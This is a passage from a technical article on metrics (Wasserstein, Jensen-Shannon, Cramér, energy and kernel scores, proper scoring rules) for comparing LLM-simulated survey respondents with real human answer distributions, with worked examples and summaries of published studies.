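| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.012 | 0.062 | 0.275 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.112 | 0.250 | 0.525 |
| Wasserstein | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Wasserstein separates A from B for the right reason, but it ties B with C. Ten people who cross the whole scale count the same as forty who move one step. Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose. Someone looking for strong opposition to a plan would find B worse, because its strong opponents have disappeared, while someone counting neutral people would find C worse. (Squaring the cumulative gaps gives the Cramér distance, which does separate B from C.)

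In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked models to simulate people of a given country, sex, age group and education level, and to rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10. Among real American men aged 30 to 49 with medium education, 37% answered 10 and the rest were spread widely over the scale. The Polish model Bielik-11B answered 5 in 90% of cases when simulating this group. The Wasserstein distance was 0.365 of its maximum of 9 steps, so Bielik's answers would have to move 3.3 steps on average to match the real ones.

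The distance assumes that the options have an order and that every step is equally large. Equal steps are doubtful for most Likert items, and the options of some survey questions have no order. The distance can also mislead when there are few human answers to compare with.

### Two scores that became standard

Much of the literature reports one of two similarity scores introduced in 2023. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models with the US public and 60 demographic groups on 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center. They rejected total variation and Kullback-Leibler because of the order of the options. If every human answers "a great deal", those measures rate a model that always answers "a fair amount" no better than one that always answers "not at all". Their score divides the Wasserstein distance by the largest possible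 value and subtracts the result from 1:

similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of options, excluding "refused", and the final score is the average over all questions. A scores 0.975, while B and C both score 0.90.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, compared an Anthropic model's answers to 2,556 questions with those of people in many countries. They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, and noted that their method would work with other measures. A, B and C score 0.888, 0.750 and 0.475 on this measure. Some of their questions have options with no order, such as one that asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. A measure that ignores order is better for such questions.

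Both scores can run from 0 to 1, but in practice they have different ranges. A simulation that answers 3 for everybody has no variety, yet it scores 0.80 on the Santurkar measure, compared with 0.37 on the Durmus measure. The Santurkar score is high because many people did answer 3 and no human answer is more than two steps away from it. A uniform guess scores 0.90 on the Santurkar measure, as high as B and C.

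Published Santurkar scores therefore make the match look closer than it is. In the original study, the scores for ideological groups ranged from 0.66 to 0.82. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) applied the score to World Values Survey questions in 66 countries and regions, and GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.862. This means that the average Wasserstein distance was about 14% of the maximum, not that 86% of its answers were right. The distance reaches its maximum only if all humans choose one end of the scale and all simulated respondents choose the other.

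Both scores were still in use in 2026. Czolgowski and Iyasele report the Wasserstein distance with the Santurkar normalisation. *Mind the Gap* (2026) combines a Wasserstein score with the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance. The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the shares and behaves much like the Jensen-Shannon distance (0.242 for B). *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) reports the Wasserstein distance, the Jensen-Shannon distance and their average.

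Merzlyakova and colleagues also point out a weakness in how researchers use the Santurkar score. They estimate that only about 40% of the questions in that dataset have clearly ordered options. One question asks whether it is better for a woman who wants to become a top executive to have children early in her career, wait until she is established, or have none. The dataset codes these options as 1, 2 and 3, so the distance treats the second as a midpoint between the others.

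Santurkar and colleagues give neutral options such as "no difference" the average code of the remaining options. If a question has two ordered options and a neutral one, the codes are 1, 2 and 1.5, so the largest possible distance is 1. The formula would still divide by N − 1 = 2, making every error look half as large as it should. Merzlyakova and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest codes.

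### When two measures disagree about the same simulation

Merzlyakova and colleagues found that the ranking of models can depend on the measure. They asked three small models 158 gender-related questions from the Santurkar dataset, ten times per question and format. In one format, the models answered freely and another model matched their answers to the original options. In this format, Mistral 7B was closer to the human distribution than Llama 8B on the Wasserstein distance (0.249 against 0.272), but further from it on the Jensen-Shannon distance (0.508 against 0.475). The two models' 95% confidence intervals did not overlap on either measure, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

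The order of the options is one possible cause, since Mistral's errors may have been more numerous but closer to the right answer. However, the team left refusals out of the Wasserstein distance and included them in the Jensen-Shannon distance, so refusing more often than people do would worsen a model's score only on the Jensen-Shannon distance. To find out whether order is responsible, an analyst would have to compute both measures over the same set of options.

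Giarimpampa and colleagues found a disagreement between two measures that both disregard order. They had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, reproduce a published survey of 20 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's computer systems for attacks. Each model simulated the whole group ten times. The team compared the results with the published percentages using the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the chi-square divergence:

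χ² = Σ (simulated share − human share)² / human share

The models appeared close to the humans on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but most were far off on chi-square, and their ranking changed markedly. Giarimpampa and colleagues explain that the models reproduced the general shape of the distributions but gave too much weight to rare options, which chi-square penalises heavily because it divides by the share of humans who chose each option.

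A five-point error raises both chi-square and the Jensen-Shannon divergence more when few people choose an option. On a question with two options, if 40% of people choose the first and the simulation puts it at 45%, chi-square is 0.01 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.002. If only 1% choose it and the simulation puts it at 6%, chi-square is 0.25 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.015.

Chi-square is therefore useful to someone who cares about rare answers, such as a company looking for an unusual complaint. But in a survey of 20 people, each person is 5% of the sample, so the shares of rare options are very uncertain. If nobody chose an option, chi-square is infinite whenever the simulation gives that option any weight. The poor chi-square results may be partly due to the small human sample rather than the models.

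### Splitting an error into a shift and a change of spread

A distance measures the size of an error but not its direction. On an ordered scale, it also helps to compute the simulated mean minus the human mean, and the simulated standard deviation minus the human one. The second difference is negative when the simulated answers vary less than the human answers, as in range restriction.

| Simulation | Wasserstein | Difference in mean | Difference in standard deviation |
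|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| B | 0.40 | +0.40 | −0.08 |
| C | 0.40 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Everyone answers 3 | 0.80 | 0.00 | −1.10 |

B and C, which have the same Wasserstein distance from the real distribution, now differ because B's answers are slightly too concentrated and C's are too spread out. The last simulation matches the real mean exactly but has no spread.

The Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the difference between the means when both use the same units. The two are equal if all the misplaced answers have to move in the same direction, as in A, B and C. If some have to move up and others down, the moves cancel out in the mean but not in the distance.

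Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) used this split to compare emulation with estimation in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*. They took human responses to 84 policy questions, with two, four or five options, from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 US adults. They divided the participants into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race, which gave 1,680 combinations of group and question. For emulation, GPT-4o-mini answered 20 times per combination as a member of the group, while for estimation it directly gave its estimate of the group's answer distribution.

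Estimation came closer than emulation to the human distribution in 77.3% of the combinations, with a normalised Wasserstein distance that was 0.107 lower on average. Its mean was also more accurate in 72.7% of them. The two methods differed most in spread. The standard deviation was 0.042 too high with estimation and 0.423 too low with emulation, mainly because the model often gave the same answer all 20 times under emulation. Emulation did better in some cases where the humans were nearly unanimous.

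Using a single persona per group probably exaggerates the lack of spread, as in the emulation experiment by Grief-Albert and colleagues. The study also covers only one model and one survey, and the survey data came out before the model's training cutoff.

The sizes of the three measures in this study can't be compared. With estimation, the average difference in means was 0.147 and the average Wasserstein distance was 0.090, which would be impossible if both used the same scale. Each measure can show whether a change of method reduces one kind of error, but comparing them can't show whether the shift or the spread is the larger problem.

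Measuring errors in the mean and spread separately reveals trade-offs that a single distance would hide. When Gong and colleagues asked the model to justify its estimate first, the Wasserstein distance fell by 0.003 and the excess spread fell by 0.013, but the error in the mean grew by 0.007. The team could also predict part of the error on new questions from the wording of the question and the group. These predictions explained 69% of the variation in the spread error and 27% of the variation in the error of the mean. For emulation, such predictions were worse than assuming the average error, so a pollster would have little warning of when emulation fails.

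*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) found a similar lack of spread when 11 models took part in nine business experiments in which people choose numbers, such as how many goods to order or how much to bid. For Llama 70B, the paper attributes more than 70% of the Wasserstein distance to errors in the spread in four of the experiments, and most of it to errors in the mean in two. These percentages are a rough guide, because the errors in the mean and standard deviation don't add up to the distance. When everyone answers 3, for example, the standard deviation is off by 1.10, which is more than the whole Wasserstein distance of 0.80.

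In the study by Zhang and colleagues, asking the model to explain its reasoning first mainly moved the mean, sometimes in the wrong direction, and seldom made the answers more varied. Gong and colleagues found a different effect, perhaps because they asked for a whole distribution, while Zhang and colleagues simulated individual decisions. Adjusting the settings that control the model's randomness improved the match more consistently but required additional runs.

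## Ranked probability, energy and kernel scores

Total variation and the Wasserstein distance compare two distributions. A scoring rule instead scores a predicted distribution against one person's answer, and the average score over many people measures how good the prediction is. Meteorologists developed such rules because they can only check a 70% chance of rain against days that were either wet or dry. An analyst with individual survey answers likewise has to check a simulated distribution against single outcomes.

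A well-designed scoring rule also implies a distance between distributions. For a single Likert item, the ranked probability score and the energy score are identical, and both are special cases of the kernel score.

### Why a scoring rule should be proper

Grading a simulation by the average number of scale steps between its answers and human answers can favor a simulation with no variety. Suppose that 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of people choose options 1 to 5. If a simulation reproduces this distribution exactly, a random simulated answer is on average 1.20 steps from a random human answer. If every simulated respondent answers 3, the average is only 0.80, which is the better score. Training a model on this score would therefore push it towards range restriction.

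A scoring rule is proper if no prediction has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other prediction has a worse one. Let S(Q, y) be the score of the simulated distribution Q when a person answers y, and S(Q, P) its average over the human distribution P. With lower scores being better, a proper rule satisfies

S(P, P) ≤ S(Q, P) for every Q

The standard reference, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), treats scores as rewards, so higher is better. Most recent work, including *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), reverses the sign.

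Gneiting and Raftery show that improper scoring rules can favor forecasts that are too narrow. They used 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. The five runs agreed too closely. Their typical spread was 2.13 millibars, while the typical error was 3.30. Gneiting and Raftery multiplied the spread by various factors and found the one with the best average score under each rule. The best factor was between 1.62 and 2.41 under four strictly proper rules, but 0.05 and 0.02 under two improper rules, which reward only the probability at or near the observed value. Forecasters who followed the improper rules would have narrowed their forecasts further. Simulated respondents also often agree too closely, so the choice of rule matters for them too.

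### The distance behind each rule

Even a perfect simulation has an average score above zero under most rules, because people differ and no single distribution can predict each of them exactly. This unavoidable part is S(P, P), called the entropy. Subtracting it leaves the part that is due to the simulation's errors:

d(Q, P) = S(Q, P) − S(P, P)

For a strictly proper rule, this distance is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The logarithmic score, −log q_y, depends only on the share the simulation gave to the person's actual answer, and its distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The Brier score adds (q_k − 1)² for the chosen option to the sum of q_k² over all the others, and its distance is Σ (p_k − q_k)².

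Many popular distances don't come from any proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery cite Leonard Savage's 1971 condition that any symmetric distance implied by a proper rule must be a multiple of (p − q)² on a question with two options. Total variation and the Wasserstein distance both equal |p − q| on such questions, so they fail this condition. The Jensen-Shannon divergence also fails, because the same five-point error produces a larger divergence when the option is rare.

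Total variation and Wasserstein distances can still be used to compare two known distributions. However, no proper score for individual answers has an average that ranks simulations as either distance does. For example, the number of steps from a simulated distribution to a single answer is a Wasserstein distance, but averaging it over people gave the perfect simulation a worse score than the simulation in which everyone answers 3. Gneiting and Raftery reject a squared version of this score for the same reason.

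A proper scoring rule guarantees only that the true distribution gets the best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. Since every simulation is imperfect, an analyst still has to decide which errors matter most.

### The ranked probability score

The ranked probability score treats an ordered scale as a series of yes-or-no questions. A five-point scale has four cut points, and at each one the question is whether the answer is k or lower. The score compares the simulated share of such answers, F_Q(k), with what the person did:

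RPS(Q, y) = Σ (F_Q(k) − s_y(k))², summed over the cut points

Here s_y(k) is a step function that equals 0 when k is below the person's answer and 1 otherwise.

In simulation A, a tenth of the respondents answer 4 instead of 3, so the cumulative shares are 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90. For a person who answers 4, the step function is 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the score is 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.47. The table gives A's score for every possible answer.

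| Person's answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of humans | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Score of A | 1.47 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 1.27 |

Weighted by the human shares, the average is 0.61. A perfect simulation would average 0.60, so A's distance from the humans is 0.01.

A short calculation gives the general formula. At one cut point, a share F_P of people are at or below k and the rest are above. The expected squared error is therefore

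F_P (1 − F_Q)² + (1 − F_P) F_Q² = (F_Q − F_P)² + F_P (1 − F_P)

The last term doesn't depend on the simulation. Summed over the cut points, it is the entropy, which is 0.09 + 0.21 + 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.60 in the example. The rest is the Cramér distance:

C(P, Q) = Σ (F_P(k) − F_Q(k))²

The Cramér distance is 0.01 for A. It is 0.04 for B, where a tenth of the respondents answer 5 instead of 1, and 0.16 for C, where four tenths answer 4 instead of 3. All three values differ, whereas total variation is the same for A and B, and the Wasserstein distance is the same for B and C.

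If a share m of respondents is misplaced by d steps in the same direction, and there are no other errors, the Wasserstein distance is d × m and the Cramér distance is d × m². Quadrupling m multiplies the Cramér distance by 16, while quadrupling d multiplies it by only 4, which is why C's Cramér distance is four times B's. An analyst who considers B's error more serious would have to change the weights of the cut points.

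When a simulation gives everyone the same answer, the ranked probability score for each person is the number of steps between that answer and the person's own. The simulation in which everyone answers 3 therefore still scores 0.80, as it did under the improper rule. The perfect simulation now scores 0.60 instead of 1.20, so it correctly ranks as the better of the two.

### The energy score

The energy score reaches the same result by comparing answers in pairs. Let X and X′ be two independent draws from the simulated distribution:

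ES(Q, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

E stands for the average. The first term is the improper score, the average number of steps between the simulated answers and the person's answer. The second term lowers the score when the simulated answers vary. For a perfect simulation of the example, the score averages 1.20 − 0.60 = 0.60. If every simulated answer is 3, the second term is zero and the score stays at 0.80.

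On one item, this is exactly the ranked probability score. The number of steps between two answers is the number of cut points that lie between them. Averaging over simulated answers therefore gives

E|X − y| = Σ (F_Q − 2 F_Q s_y + s_y)

½ E|X − X′| = Σ F_Q (1 − F_Q)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves Σ (F_Q − s_y)². For simulation A and a person who answers 4, the two terms are 1.10 and 0.63, so the difference is again 0.47.

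The matching distance between a simulated answer X and a human answer Y is the energy distance:

D(P, Q) = 2 E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

For A this is 2 × 1.24 − 1.26 − 1.20 = 0.02, twice the Cramér distance. The factor of two holds for any single item, and Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013) note in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* that it holds for numerical variables in general. Some software reports the square root of the energy distance, so the result for B could be 0.04 (the Cramér distance), 0.08 (the energy distance) or 0.28 (its square root).

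The number of simulated answers also affects the result. If an analyst draws 20 answers from a perfect simulation and treats their shares as the distribution, the Cramér distance from the human distribution averages 0.03, three times A's distance. Waghmare and Ziegel give an unbiased version of the score, which averages |X − X′| only over pairs of different draws. With this correction, a perfect simulation can get a slightly negative distance.

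### From one answer to a set of answers

Because the formula compares pairs, it also works when y is a list of one person's answers to several questions. The analyst then replaces the number of steps with the straight-line distance between two lists, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences. The statisticians Gábor Székely and Maria Rizzo introduced the energy distance in this form in 2004. The name comes from a resemblance to potential energy in physics.

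The analyst can also raise each distance to a power β. Gneiting and Raftery, building on Székely's work, show that the energy score is strictly proper for any β between 0 and 2 if the averages are finite, as they always are on a survey scale. When β is 2, the score becomes the squared distance between the person's answers and the simulated mean. It is then proper but not strictly proper, because any two distributions with the same mean get the same score.

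The town with two housing questions shows the difference. The human residents split evenly among the answer pairs (5, 4), (4, 5), (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the simulated residents among (4, 1), (1, 4), (5, 2) and (2, 5). With an exponent of 1, a human pair and a simulated pair are 3.08 apart on average, while two independent draws from the same group are 2.53 apart on average. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 3.08 − 2.53 − 2.53 = 1.10. With an exponent of 2, it is zero because both groups average 3 on each question.

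The exponent is usually 1, but that may not be the most sensitive choice. Simulations in Stock's doctoral dissertation suggest that smaller exponents usually make the energy score better at telling distributions apart. Sejdinovic and colleagues also found that other members of this family can give more powerful statistical tests.

### The kernel score

The kernel score lets the analyst decide how similar any two answers are. The analyst fills in a table K, called a kernel, whose entry k_ij is the similarity of options i and j. If e_y is the distribution in which everybody gives the observed answer y, the score and its distance are

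KS(Q, y) = (q − e_y)ᵀ K (q − e_y)

d(Q, P) = (q − p)ᵀ K (q − p)

For every pair of options, the analyst multiplies the errors in their shares by each other and by the options' similarity, then adds up the results. Machine learning researchers call this distance the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD.

If the only error is that a share m of simulated respondents gives answer j instead of i, the distance is m² (k_ii + k_jj − 2 k_ij). This distance is smaller when the two options are more similar.

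The choice of table gives the earlier scores:

- **Identity matrix:** each option has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0 to all others. The result is the Brier score, which ignores order.
- **Negative scale distance:** the similarity is minus the number of steps between two options. The distance is then the energy distance. Adding the same constant to every entry changes nothing, because the errors sum to zero, so a five-point scale can also use 4 minus the number of steps.
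- **Gaussian kernel:** the similarity is exp(−(i − j)² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical answers and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ determines how fast it falls.

The next table applies these kernels to A, B, C and the simulation in which everyone answers 3.

| Kernel | A | B | C | Everyone answers 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (Brier) | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.320 | 0.460 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.25 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.320 | 0.460 |
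| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.126 | 0.197 |
| Gaussian, σ = 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 0.0016 | 0.0001 |
| Negative scale distance (energy) | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.320 | 0.400 |

With a narrow Gaussian kernel, even neighbouring options count as unrelated, and the results match those of the Brier score. With a very wide kernel, all options count as almost the same, and the distance depends almost entirely on the difference between the means. A simulation with no variety then does as well as A. The Gaussian kernel is strictly proper at every width, but at σ = 10 the difference from a perfect simulation is so small that sampling error would hide it. An MMD is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst also reports the kernel and its width.

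The energy distance has no width to set. Recoding a scale from 1–5 to 0–100 multiplies all energy distances by the same factor, so the ranking of simulations stays the same. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the energy scores are the only kernel scores based solely on the straight-line distance between answers that have this property. With a Gaussian kernel, recoding can change the ranking unless the analyst rescales the width too.

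Statisticians had used energy distances and machine learning researchers had used MMD for years before Sejdinovic and colleagues proved that the two are equivalent. If a table of distances can't produce a negative energy distance, there is a kernel whose MMD matches its energy distance. Every kernel can also be turned back into distances.

Waghmare and Ziegel show that, under mild conditions, a proper scoring rule has a symmetric distance only if it is equivalent to a kernel score. An analyst who wants a proper rule for individual answers and a distance that is the same in both directions between simulation and humans therefore has to use a kernel score. The analyst still has to choose the kernel's table of values for each pair of answers.

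### A similarity table with "don't know"

A custom table of similarities is useful when some options have an order and others don't. "Don't know" has no place on a scale of agreement, so the ranked probability score and the Wasserstein distance can include it only by giving it an arbitrary position. A kernel can treat it as equally far from every answer. In this table for a five-point scale, similarity is 4 minus the distance, and "don't know" is two steps from every answer, the same distance as the midpoint from either end.

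| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Don't know | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If a simulation misplaces a tenth of the respondents, the distance is 0.02 for an error of one step, 0.04 for an error between "don't know" and any answer, and 0.08 for an error from one end of the scale to the other.

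A table of distances between answers can look reasonable and still give an improper score. Suppose the analyst puts "don't know" half a step from every option on a five-point scale. If all humans answer "don't know", a simulation that splits evenly between 1 and 5 gets a distance of −1, which is better than a perfect simulation's zero. For the score to be strictly proper, "don't know" has to be more than one step from each option. To check any table, the analyst can use statistical software to centre the rows and columns so that they average zero, then confirm that no eigenvalue is positive.

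Where to place "don't know" is still a judgement, and it can change the result. On the question about limiting zoning rules, 29% of Americans didn't know, but none of the simulated respondents gave that answer. The energy distance is 0.10 if "don't know" is half a step from each side, and 0.18 if it is a full step away.

### Spacing, weights and scales of different lengths

The ranked probability score uses no numerical codes for the answers, so it may seem to avoid assuming that all steps between them are equal. Thuy, Loginova and Benoit (2025) make this argument in *Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation*, where they use the score to grade predictions of how hard exam questions are. They contrast the score with the root mean square error, which treats difficulty levels as numbers.

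The argument is only partly right, because the score needs only the order of the levels to define its cut points but weights every cut point equally. It is also identical to the energy score on the equally spaced codes 1 to 5. Thuy and colleagues themselves note that when a model predicts a single level, the score reduces to the mean absolute error, which counts every step between adjacent levels as one.

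Analysts can change this by giving each cut point its own weight:

C_w(P, Q) = Σ w_k (F_P(k) − F_Q(k))²

A weight of 2 at the last cut point has the same effect as placing "agree" and "strongly agree" two steps apart. The rule stays strictly proper as long as all weights are above zero. With double weight on the steps at both ends, A, B and C score 0.01, 0.06 and 0.16, so the ranking doesn't change. B would score worse than C only if the first cut point had more than 13 times the weight of the others. If an analyst only wants to know how many people strongly disagree, comparing that one share is simpler.

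Since nobody knows the true spacing between points on a Likert scale, an analyst can try several plausible sets of weights and check whether the same simulation scores best under each. The analyst should choose these weights, like the rest of the measure, before seeing the results.

Weighting people is riskier than weighting cut points. Thuy and colleagues propose a "balanced" ranked probability score, which weights each observation in inverse proportion to how common its true level is. This suits their purpose because they want a model to recognise rare difficulty levels as well as common ones. It would be a mistake for judging response distributions, because each option would count equally no matter how many people chose it, and the best possible prediction would be 20% for every option. In the example, a uniform guess would score 0.80, which is better than the 0.84 for a perfect simulation.

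Questions with more options can have larger distances. The maximum Cramér distance equals the number of cut points, which is 4 on a five-point scale and 10 on an eleven-point scale. Dividing by this number gives the average squared gap per cut point, which lies between 0 and 1. The score stays proper because the divisor depends only on the scale. For distances between whole sets of answers, the analyst should first rescale each question to the same range, or the questions with the most options will dominate the result.

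Some forecasters instead divide by the score of a simple reference forecast to show how much better their own forecast is. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying rule is proper, although for the Brier score the problem shrinks as the number of forecasts grows. They also warn against comparing average scores from different sets of cases. A score of 0.30 on a question where nearly everyone agrees could reflect a worse simulation than 0.61 on a question that divides people. Subtracting the entropy removes the part of the score that comes from disagreement among respondents, so the resulting distances are easier to compare across questions than raw scores.

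### Should a near miss count for something?

The ranked probability score gives partial credit for predictions close to the observed answer, and statisticians disagree about whether a score should. Suppose a person answers 4. One simulation gives 40% to option 4 and 60% to option 3, while another gives 50% to option 4 and 50% to option 1. The ranked probability score is better for the first simulation (0.36 against 0.75, where lower is better), because the probability it misplaced is only one option away from the answer. The logarithmic score is better for the second (0.69 against 0.92, where lower is also better), because it gave more probability to the observed answer.

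Gneiting and Raftery recount that José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability assigned to the true value, or to a small interval around it, should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. Under regularity conditions, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper rule that meets this requirement. By then, atmospheric scientists such as Edward Epstein had taken the opposite view and proposed scores that also depend on how far the predicted values are from the true one.

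Football forecasters revived the dispute over whether a score should be sensitive to distance. Anthony Constantinou and Norman Fenton argued in 2012 that match forecasts need the ranked probability score, because a draw lies between a home win and an away win. Edward Wheatcroft replied in 2021 that sensitivity to distance does not help a score serve its usual purposes. In his simulation experiments, the logarithmic score was more effective at identifying the better forecast than the ranked probability score or the Brier score.

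Wheatcroft's case is strongest when the aim is to find the better of two forecasters from a limited number of matches. An analyst of survey simulations usually has hundreds of answers per question and knows in advance that no simulation is perfect, and so needs to judge how much harm the errors would do. If the survey feeds into an average rating, mistaking "agree" for "strongly agree" does little harm, and a score that gives credit for near misses is appropriate. If a company only counts the customers who say they will definitely buy, mistaking "probably" for "definitely" does as much harm as a larger error. The logarithmic score also has a practical drawback for simulated samples, because it becomes infinite if even one person gives an answer that no simulated respondent gave.

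### Use with simulated respondents

The most extensive application to simulated respondents is *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025), which aims to build a set of personas whose answers, taken together, match those of a real population. A language model first summarised the posts of individual bloggers, Reddit users and Twitter users into short personas. A check then removed poor ones, leaving more than 160,000.

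The team then had models answer a 50-item personality test as each persona and compared the answers with those of one million people. They kept the 70% of personas whose answers were most underrepresented in the pool relative to the humans. From these they sampled 5,000, giving more weight to personas whose answers were close to human ones. They measured the result with MMD on four psychological scales and with energy distance on two large surveys. They also used the Fréchet distance, which compares means and covariances, and two versions of the Wasserstein distance.

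The table gives the MMD from the human answers. The personality results are for Qwen2.5-72B. The selection used human data only from the personality test.

| Personas | Personality test | Future orientation | Firstborn traits | Grit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best competing set | 0.270 | 0.089 | 0.256 | 0.430 |
| New personas before selection | 0.239 | 0.070 | 0.247 | 0.275 |
| New personas after selection | 0.089 | 0.064 | 0.219 | 0.262 |

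Selection reduced the MMD by 63% on the personality test, but by only 5% to 12% on the other three scales. The personality test was used for selection, so a large improvement on it is expected, and the other scales are fairer evidence. On those scales, much of the advantage over competing sets existed before selection, which suggests that basing personas on people's own writing helped more than matching their distribution did.

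To simulate specific populations, Hu and colleagues had a model find suitable personas and rewrite them, for example as American teenagers. On a survey of US high-school students, this reduced the energy distance from 1.73 to 0.75, perhaps because rewriting a persona as a teenager changes much of what the survey asks about, such as school life and risky behaviour. On World Values Survey questions, the distance fell less, from 2.32 to 1.80 for North America, from 1.93 to 1.74 for Western Europe, and only from 2.00 to 1.96 for East Asia.

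These numbers are comparable only within the same column or survey. An energy distance of 1.80 covers many questions at once, so it isn't comparable to simulation B's 0.08, which covers one. MMD also depends on the kernel. One of the study's baselines, Llama 3 without a persona, has an MMD of 2.19. A single Gaussian kernel with a maximum similarity of 1 can't produce a value above 2, so the study must have used a different kernel or a combination of several.

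Hu and colleagues also average their four measures into one overall error, and report that it was 19.1% lower for the targeted personas than for a competing set, AlignX. On the World Values Survey, the Fréchet distance was around 20, while the other three measures were below 4. For AlignX, the Fréchet distance makes up 83% of the total, so the average depends little on the energy distance.

In *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026) apply scoring rules to predictions about individuals rather than populations. A language model first estimates how each of many personas would answer every question. When a new person answers a few questions, the method gives more weight to the personas that would probably have answered the same way, then predicts the person's other answers as a distribution. Wang and colleagues evaluate these predictions with proper scoring rules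 because an estimate based on imperfect personas may be overconfident. They give the logarithmic and Brier scores as standard examples. Neither accounts for the order of the options, so the ranked probability score would be a natural addition for questions on an ordered scale.

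## Scoring a simulation against single human answers

Most surveys ask each person a question only once, so an analyst who checks a simulation person by person can compare each prediction with only one answer. Several common measures, including accuracy, can then give a better score to a simulation whose answers vary too little than to a perfect one.

### Why always answering 3 can look better than a perfect simulation

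In the earlier examples, 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of people choose options 1 to 5. A perfect simulation gives every person these probabilities, while a collapsed simulation answers 3 for everyone. Neither uses any information about individuals. The table shows their average scores by the person's answer.

| Person's answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of humans | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – |
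| Wasserstein, perfect | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.20 |
| Wasserstein, collapsed | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Ranked probability score, perfect | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.60 |
| Ranked probability score, collapsed | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.80 |

The collapsed simulation is at least as close as the perfect one to every possible answer when measured by Wasserstein distance. The perfect simulation correctly gets the better ranked probability score.

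Counting exact matches also favours the collapsed simulation. An answer drawn from the perfect simulation matches the person's answer 26% of the time (0.10² + 0.20² + 0.40² + 0.20² + 0.10²), while the collapsed simulation, which always answers 3, matches 40% of the time. Total variation distance has the same fault, because the distance between a simulation and a single answer is 1 minus the probability the simulation gave that answer. It averages 0.74 for the perfect simulation and 0.60 for the collapsed one.

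This happens because each measure is an average over the simulated answers, weighted by how often the simulation gives each one. A simulated 3 is 0.8 steps from a human answer on average, a 2 or 4 is 1.2 steps away, and a 1 or 5 is 2.0 steps away, so replacing any other answer with a 3 always improves the score. A simulation gets the best possible score by always giving the median human answer or, if the measure counts hits, the most common one. The ranked probability score avoids this because it also rewards variety among the simulated answers.

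Always guessing 3 is the best strategy here if the task is only to guess each person's answer, but it is a mistake to treat those guesses as a simulated population.

A proper scoring rule doesn't help if each simulated respondent gives just one answer. The ranked probability score then equals the number of steps between the simulated and human answers, which again averages 1.20 for the perfect simulation and 0.80 for the collapsed one. The analyst needs either stated probabilities for each person or at least two simulated answers. With two, the unbiased energy score is their average distance from the human answer minus half the distance between the two simulated answers. It averages 0.60 for the perfect simulation and 0.80 for the collapsed one.

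### How the problem fades with more human answers

Climate scientists face a similar problem when they compare simulated temperatures with a limited number of observations. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, extended propriety to distances for this purpose. They call a distance k-proper if no simulation has a smaller expected distance from k observations than the true distribution has. They prove that every distance derived from a proper scoring rule is k-proper for any number of observations. Such distances include the Cramér distance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the distance behind the Brier score.

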